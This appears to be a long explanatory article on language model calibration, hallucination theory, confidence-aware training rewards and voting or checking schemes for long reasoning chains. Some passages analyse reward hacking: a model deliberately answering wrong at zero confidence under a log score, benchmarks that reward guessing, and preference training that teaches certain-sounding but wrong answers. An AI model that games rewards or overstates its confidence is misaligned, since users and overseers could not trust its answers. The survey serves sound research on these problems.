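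A model may also give different answers because the question is ambiguous, not because it lacks knowledge. When answers are longer than a number or a multiple-choice option, a program comparing them may treat two phrasings of one answer as different, or two different answers as the same.

### Signals inside the model

A model's activations may contain better information about its errors than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for such information in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times to measure how often the model answered correctly, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations. They had not asked the models about confidence.

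In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across bins of questions. The output was on average 1.88 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the outputs for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91.

Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions shows how closely they match. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

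They also found that adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations changed the stated confidence. On math problems, they could set Mistral-7B's average stated confidence anywhere from 23 to 99 percent. This indicates that the confidence direction affects what the model writes.

The small cosine is weaker evidence of a separation than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Two probes can also use different activations and still give similar results, because different activations can vary together. A direct test would compare the two probes' outputs on the same questions.

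The relationship also depended on the prompt. Using a different method to find the directions, Miao and Ungar obtained a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. If stated confidence followed this reversal, models would tend to be more confident when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues also asked for the answer and the confidence together, but found that confidence rose with accuracy. The reversal may therefore be limited to small models, or may have little effect on stated confidence.

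Kumaran's probe of Gemma 4 31B found far less information about correctness, with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Combining the model's stated confidence with its token probabilities did roughly as well. A probe that predicted whether the model would later keep its answer reached 0.94. The studies used different models, questions and targets. Miao and Ungar predicted how often a model gets a question right over many attempts, which partly measures the difficulty of the question, while Kumaran predicted whether one particular answer was right. It is therefore too early to conclude that models generally contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

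### Confidence in each claim of a long answer

Most of these studies use questions with one answer, but a long response needs a confidence value for each claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) tests such values on open models from that year. The researchers graded each claim against Wikipedia and Google Search. To measure agreement, they generated further responses to the same prompt and counted how many supported each claim.

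The table gives the AUROC of three methods for the three smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompts asked for biographies, detailed answers (in LongFact), or information about things real chatbot users had mentioned.

| Prompts | Agreement | P(True), with the full response or prompt | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.82–0.84 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.64–0.71 |
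| LongFact | 0.77–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Topics from chatbot users | 0.81–0.83 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.68–0.80 |

Agreement was the best method in eight of the nine comparisons. If a model with 98 percent accuracy per claim had the same AUROC, its errors could be distributed much as in the last row of the thousand-claim table, with 16 of the 20 false claims among the 200 least confident. If its AUROC were closer to that of stated confidence in Kumaran's tests, the middle row would be a better guide. But a more accurate model would avoid many of the errors that small models make, so its AUROC may differ from theirs.

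Choosing a method by its ECE can mean picking the one that is worst at telling true claims from false ones. For Qwen2-7B on LongFact, stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the five methods in the study, 0.035, but also the lowest AUROC, 0.63. Agreement had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a much better AUROC, 0.82.

A claim's confidence score also depends on how the method counts responses that don't mention the claim. Suppose two of ten further responses support a claim and the other eight don't mention it. Counting support among all ten gives a confidence of 20 percent, while counting only responses that support or contradict the claim gives 100 percent. The second approach had an AUROC of just 0.59 to 0.66, so a claim's absence from other responses is useful evidence against it. But counting all ten also gives low confidence to a true but minor detail if the model rarely mentions it.

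Models looked better calibrated when the researchers compared the average confidence in a response with the share of its claims that were true. Averaging can hide errors in individual claims. If a response has five true claims with 0 percent confidence and five false ones with 100 percent, its average confidence of 50 percent matches its accuracy, even though the confidence in every claim is wrong.

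More recent work supports scoring each claim separately. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways to measure agreement. Estimating how strongly each further response implies the claim, then averaging the estimates, worked as well as or better than more complex methods. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences, as expected, since a sentence can mix true and false claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which presents a way to train models to give a confidence for each claim, puts more weight on the AUROC than on the ECE because readers need to separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

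These studies grade facts in finished answers, not the steps of a reasoning chain. An unsound step can have high confidence because it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. Mei and colleagues call for new tests of calibration at the intermediate steps of a solution.

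## Why are models confident when they are wrong, and can training change it?

Developers train a language model in two stages: pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces false claims to both stages. It argues that pretraining produces errors about rare facts, and that the tests developers use in post-training reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

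### Errors about rare facts

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for their co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A model can learn spelling from patterns that recur across many texts, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. Suppose the training text contains a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. According to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. About 20 percent of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the source will also give dates for such people about 20 percent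 of the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because that date appears in many texts.

The theorem in the OpenAI paper makes this precise for facts without any pattern. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from the training text. If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 8 percent with a million examples and 18 percent with a hundred million.

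### Why writing is harder than recognising

A more general result in the same paper, which covers any kind of error, shows that a model that can't tell valid texts from errors must also write errors. The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Let a be the share of errors the classifier accepts, and b the share of the training text, all of which is valid, that it rejects.

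1. Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/E, so the model gives these errors a total probability of at least a.
2. If the model matches the training text, it gives a total probability of b to everything the classifier rejects. The V valid texts can account for at most V/E of this, so at least b − V/E goes to errors.

Adding the two parts gives

error rate ≥ a + b − V/E − δ

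where δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to accepted texts and their share of the training text. The researchers call δ a measure of miscalibration, but it concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence a model states.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Then a = 0, b = 1 and δ = 0, so the minimum error rate is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. The actual error rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

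A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output differs so much from the training text that δ is large. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, because when a model assigns accepted texts too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

Pretraining alone therefore explains the model's errors but not its confidence. In the birthday example, the model gives only a 0.3 percent probability to whichever date it writes. The reader can't see that probability, because the sentence gives the date without any sign of doubt.

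### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the OpenAI paper grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit but may still score an abstention below a response that contains a hallucination.

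The researchers propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows the expected score for several thresholds.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 | t = 0.98, penalty 49 |
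|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −4.0 | −24.0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 98% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so it rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right.

At t = 0.98, a model that makes a thousand claims, 980 of them true, scores 980 − 20 × 49 = 0, the same as if it had made none. If it has the same 98 percent confidence in every claim, it can't improve on this by abstaining. If instead 16 of the 20 false claims are among the 200 in which it has the least confidence, it can abstain on those 200 and score 796 − 4 × 49 = 600. It then withholds 184 true claims to avoid 16 false ones.

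No single threshold suits every question, because a wrong weight limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, therefore recommends stating the scoring rule in the question so that a model can adjust how often it abstains.

They tried this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. Every model scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so fewer than 75 percent of its answers were right at the lower penalty and fewer than 90 percent at the higher one.

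Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. When the question did not mention scoring, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty tested. It also improved the score with no penalty, but in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

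### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier version of the theory, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, counts only what is in the training text as true. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it is true. The 2025 version avoids this problem by dividing texts directly into valid ones and errors. It assumes that the training text contains no errors, but the researchers expect the many errors in real training text to raise models' error rates.

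The OpenAI paper argues that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that imitate their training text, though others have argued that they are inevitable in general. Its counterexample is a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which could answer the questions those cover and write "I don't know" to everything else. This shows that a system can avoid hallucinating, but not that it can do so and still be as useful as a chatbot.

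The theory also counts errors per response, not per claim. The researchers acknowledge that measuring degrees of error would be more natural for long responses, and that their three categories (right, wrong and abstaining) leave out hedged answers.

The argument about benchmarks has less direct support than the theorems. Guessing does raise scores, but the argument doesn't establish how much those scores influence developers' training. Some models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstain often even though most benchmarks reward guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Developers can evidently reduce guessing before benchmarks change, though their models may lose a few points of accuracy.

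### How post-training raises confidence

In preference training, raters compare responses, and the developer trains the model to write the kind the raters prefer. If raters can't check a date, they may prefer the response that sounds more certain. Training on such choices would teach the model to sound certain whether or not it is right.

Reinforcement learning can also make token probabilities too high even when the raters judge correctly. Suppose answer A has a 60 percent chance of being right and answer B has 40 percent. In pretraining, a model does best by giving A and B those same probabilities. If it then picks its answers according to them, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. Always writing A would raise this to 60 percent, so training for reward pushes the probability of A towards 100 percent, although A's chance of being right is still 60 percent.

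GPT-4's calibration declined after reinforcement learning, which fits both explanations. OpenAI compared the model only before and after training, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. The OpenAI paper also cites evidence that preference training reduces errors such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

Developers also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess earns the same reward as an abstention. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence level given with the answer.

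In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on mathematics and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. For some questions, they removed one or both passages. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the newer Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of each model's stated confidence before and after training.

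| Study and training questions | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | mathematics | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | five other sets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 |
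| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | mathematics | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | eight other sets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 |

In all three cases, calibration improved on the kind of question used in training and worsened on others. Calibration can improve without a model becoming less confident in its answers. The first model's ECE on HotpotQA fell because it got more answers right. After training on HotpotQA, it was wrong on 37 percent of those questions and had an ECE of 0.37, as it would if it gave 100 percent confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

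### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that stated confidence matters. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, examines its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

z − (q − z)²

Training can give a model a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that number and the model's stated confidence. A right answer with 90 percent confidence then scores 0.99, a wrong answer with 90 percent confidence scores −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10 percent confidence scores −0.01. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right.

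If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence.

If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the model can earn more by answering wrong on purpose, even though both are proper scoring rules. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 percent confidence earns 0.

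The table compares the usual right-or-wrong reward with RLCR.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

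RLCR hardly changed accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and it improved calibration and discrimination everywhere. But an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

The new reward accounts for most of the improvement on HotpotQA. Asking the ordinary model to examine its uncertainty, without retraining it, lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The examination also makes responses longer. They averaged 249 tokens with RLCR and 92 with the ordinary model. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the examination, the average fell to 113 tokens and the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

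A variant for mathematics, which was first trained on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis, was better calibrated but less accurate. On other subjects it was right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for RLCR alone. The researchers suspect that the extra training made the model forget some of what it had learned.

### A small model trained on mathematics

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried using the t/(1 − t) penalty directly as a reward. For each training problem, they chose a random threshold and told it to the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was, and too often when there was no penalty. They attribute this failure to unstable training. The size of the penalties may have contributed, since a wrong answer loses 1 point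 at a threshold of 50 percent but 99 points at 99 percent.

They then had the model state its confidence p and used a program to determine whether to abstain at each threshold t. To keep the rewards small, they rescaled them to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the reward is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward, so rewarding a model for accurate confidence amounts to training it for every threshold at once.

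On 100 very hard math problems, training with this reward raised the model's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5. The model's accuracy was 39.5 percent, slightly higher than the 36.1 percent of a copy trained with the usual reward.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA, although they had trained it only on mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
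|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, after training | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The small model matched the calibration error of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not that of Grok 4 or GPT-5. If both models were consistently overconfident, these figures imply that Gemini stated nearly 100 percent confidence on average and was right 55 percent of the time, while the small model stated about 52 percent and was right 6 percent of the time. The small model could have had almost no calibration error by always stating 6 percent, so matching Gemini is less impressive than it looks.

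The rise in AUROC is better evidence that some of what the model learned from mathematics carried over to facts. It fits OpenAI's suggestion that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. A model that has no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained models to state a confidence for each step of a written solution. They only knew whether the final answer was right, so they had to combine the step confidences into one value. Multiplying them follows the product formula for independent errors, but it let the model be overconfident about every step. For example, ten steps at 80 percent multiply to 11 percent, which may be a reasonable confidence for the whole solution even if most of the steps are wrong. Using the lowest value instead rewards the model for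 identifying the weakest step. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 before training to 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest value.

### Widening the range of confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes during training. A model that states 95 percent confidence in nearly every answer will rarely state 40 percent, so it gets little chance to learn when 40 percent would be better. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their responses. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, which means its confidence moved closer to its average accuracy but it did not learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

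Their remedy, CalibSFT, is an extra stage before reinforcement learning that trains the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of the 50 answers that are right and a score for that answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of (0.6 + 1)/2 = 80 percent and the wrong ones (0.6 + 0)/2 = 30 percent. The average target is still 60 percent, the model's accuracy on that question.

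Many questions are so easy that the model always gets them right or so hard that it never does, so 61 percent of the targets were exactly 0 or 100 percent. The researchers therefore selected equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all of these examples but learns reasoning only from those with right answers, so that it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods that reward accurate confidence. CalibSFT lowered the average ECE and raised the average AUROC for all five, both on mathematics and on other subjects. With RLCR, the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight other datasets, several of which test factual knowledge. Average accuracy rose by one or two points.

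Discrimination improved much less on the other sets, with the AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.71. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning cut the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. A model can therefore learn from mathematics to be less confident about facts in general without getting better at recognising which of its claims are wrong.

### Training a model that is already 98 percent accurate

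The models that these three groups trained had average accuracies below 80 percent. For a model that is right 98 percent of the time, the RLCR reward would provide very little incentive to separate true claims from false ones. Suppose such a model makes 1,000 claims, 20 of them false. If it states 98 percent confidence for every claim, its average reward is 0.9604. If it instead states 92 percent for 200 claims that include 16 of the false ones, and 99.5 percent for the other 800, its average reward is 0.9613. The second set of confidence levels is far more useful to a reader looking for errors, but its average reward is only 0.0009 higher.

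A penalty based on a 98 percent threshold gives a stronger incentive. On the scale that Wu and colleagues used, from −1 to 1, the first model would earn 0.960 per claim and the second 0.984 if it abstained on the 200 doubtful claims. That difference is about 27 times as large. Their failed attempt used random thresholds, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn from a single high threshold.

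## Can checking keep a long chain reliable?

A model with 98 percent accuracy makes an average of 20 false claims in a thousand. If a check catches 80 percent of them and someone corrects those, 4 remain. A second check that also catches 80 percent would reduce the average to 0.8, provided its misses are independent of the first check's. If both checks miss the same errors, all 4 remain.

Without checking, a chain of 100 necessary steps has a 13 percent chance of containing no error if each step is 98 percent likely to be correct. The chance rises to 67 percent if checking leaves 4 errors per thousand steps, and to 92 percent if it leaves 0.8 per thousand.

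### Voting

One way to check a step is to have the model attempt it several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts at 98 percent accuracy, the majority fails only if at least two attempts are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

The error rate per step falls from 2 percent to 0.12 percent, and the chance that all 100 necessary steps succeed rises from 13 percent to 89 percent. Five attempts per step would raise that chance to 99 percent.

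Voting can't correct an error that the model repeats. Suppose that on 1 percent of steps the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and that its other errors are independent and bring its overall accuracy down to 98 percent. The majority of three attempts is then wrong on 1.03 percent of steps, and the 100-step chain succeeds 36 percent of the time. Even with unlimited votes, it would succeed only 37 percent of the time. If the model repeated all its errors, voting would leave the chain's chance of success at 13 percent.

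### Different models, same mistakes

Using several models may not solve this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking whether a step is valid. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people.

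All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. The majority verdict was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model and the 94 percent that Kohli calculates for independent voters. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

To express the overlap as a number, Kohli used the same correction that statisticians apply to claims from one response. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

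k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. People disagree on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the equivalent number of independent voters was also about two on a different test, in which models chose the better of two responses.

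If voters are each 98 percent accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, any two are both wrong on 0.8 percent of steps. A majority vote of three fails whenever two voters are wrong, so its error rate is at least 0.8 percent, nearly seven times the rate for independent voters. The 100-step chain would succeed at most 45 percent of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found similar overlap among ten models that judged responses, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated between two judges that differed only in their random training seed than between different models on average, so repeating a check with a near-copy of the same model adds less than using a different model.

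*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The vote did worse than the best model partly because of these shared errors and partly because a simple majority gives weak models as much influence as strong ones.

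### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked well on one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

The system, called MAKER, first splits the task into single moves and calls the model once for each. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns its move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call. Because the prompt leaves out the moves before that, it doesn't grow as the solution gets longer.

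The program then repeats each call until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a model with 98 percent accuracy per step, assuming independent votes.

| Required lead k | Error rate per step | Chance of no error in 100 steps | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 steps |
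|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 2% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 96% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.00085% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.000017% | over 99.99% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.00000035% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 49, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Requiring a lead of five takes an average of about 5.2 votes per step, because most steps need only five.

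GPT-4.1 mini's error rate on single moves was on the order of one in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a lead of two would give a 35 percent chance of a flawless solution, and a lead of three would give a 99.9 percent chance. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three.

MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes, rejecting any that are longer than 750 tokens or don't follow the required format. In the tests, responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the most dangerous errors for a voting system.

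Some errors were still shared across responses. At step 10,241, the program needed 18 votes to reach a decision. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and one peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2. The right move was to take disk 2 from the top of this peg. In several responses, the model treated disk 14 as the top disk because it came first in the list, and placed disk 13 on it.

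In an earlier test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. If each run contained about ten errors, the model probably didn't repeat a large share of them. The test can't rule out a few steps in a million that the model gets wrong repeatedly, and one such step would ruin the solution.

The puzzle suits this method. The researchers knew the strategy and gave it to the model, so the model never had to plan. They also knew in advance what counts as a step. Each move depends only on the position of the disks and the previous move, and it has a single right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches. Two correct summaries of the same legal case, by comparison, would rarely match word for word.

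The model's errors on the puzzle also seem to be mostly random, and voting is good at removing random errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes tests on a version with shuffled disk labels, where the results fit an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test tasks in which models also choose how to divide the work, though these problems still have exact answers. Their system let models vote on how to split a multiplication, solve the parts and combine the results. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

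### When a few steps are very hard

The same approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, in which the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them along a line. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. With one call per move, o4-mini could not solve puzzles with more than 11 pieces on each side (143 moves), even though the prompt contained the full strategy.

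Most moves had an error rate near zero, but with 12 or more pieces, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on these moves more likely. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of choosing the right move to 23 percent. And since each call starts from the position it receives, a later call cannot undo the mistake.

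Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses extra computation only when the model's answers to a step differ. The model first answers the step several times, and if all the answers agree, the program accepts the move. Otherwise, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the program chooses the current move by a vote among these plans. Planning ahead can expose a bad move because it soon leads to an impossible position. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, LEAD accepts it without further checking.

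The hard steps differed considerably between models, so a panel of different models could help here. This contrasts with the results on sentence pairs and Colombian law. Perhaps each model makes its own slips when carrying out a known procedure, while misconceptions come from text that all the models trained on.

### Keeping results that pass a check

Instead of voting, a system can check each step, keep the result if it passes and try again if it fails. This is risky because mistakes left in a model's input can lead to more mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues' experiments showed. Liu and colleagues analysed when such a system can safely build on its earlier results.

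The reliability of a checked chain depends on the share of accepted steps that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of steps right, and a check passes every correct step and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the check accepts 980 correct steps and 4 wrong ones, so 0.41 percent of accepted steps are wrong. Allowing more retries makes the system less likely to get stuck, but it doesn't change this rate, because retries replace only rejected steps. At this rate, a chain of 100 accepted steps would be entirely correct about 67 percent of the time. To raise that to 90 percent, the check would have to catch about 95 percent of the wrong steps.

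Wrongly rejecting a correct step does much less harm than accepting a wrong one, since it only requires another attempt. In a hypothetical example from Liu and colleagues, the check rejects half of all attempts, and only 0.02 percent of the steps it accepts are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, a 100-step chain succeeds at least 95.6 percent of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. A strict check can therefore be better than a lenient one even if it rejects many correct steps. The example assumes that each attempt at a step has the same chance of passing, whatever happened before. On one of o4-mini's hard steps in Checkers Jumping, that chance could be very low.

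Their experiments don't test this theory directly. They gave models pairs of math problems and measured success on the second. Four DeepSeek models solved it 36.2 percent of the time without any material from the first problem, 57.2 percent with the first problem's answer, and 58.3 percent with its reasoning as well. Because the second problem didn't depend on the first, the 21-point gain with the answer can't come from sparing the models the work of re-deriving a result they needed. The prompts also contained different instructions.

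### How well models find errors in reasoning

The calculations above assume a check that catches 80 percent of errors. In 2025, language models caught a much smaller share in long reasoning chains. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 chains in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average chain had about 16 sections, and human experts marked every section that contained an error. The researchers then asked models to list the faulty sections.

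| Model | Share of faulty sections found | Share of flagged sections that were faulty | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 33% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 28% | 31% | 27% |

GPT-4 Turbo did best of the models tested. At the rate it caught errors, it would miss about 9 of 20 false claims, and most of its flags were false alarms. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, did worse than GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek-V3, which does not use long reasoning, recognised calculation errors better than wrong choices of strategy.

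Models were also worse at finding errors in their own work. DeepSeek-R1's F1 score was 36 percent lower on its own chains than on other models' chains. One would expect this if a model's checks and its reasoning share blind spots.

All these models were released by early 2025, so current ones probably find more errors. He and colleagues also selected chains that were likely to contain errors. If a checker with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate were used on chains that are 98 percent accurate per claim, an even larger share of its alarms would be false.

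A newer checker uses the structure of the chain. In *LCoT-GV*, Jaulmes and Alam (2026) split each chain at words such as "So" and "Wait", and used a small language model to label which steps support or contradict each other. They then trained a neural network on the resulting graphs to predict whether the final answer was right. Its predictions were correct 77 percent of the time on a set in which half the answers were wrong, with accuracy of 88 percent on programming and 72 percent on a set of math problems.

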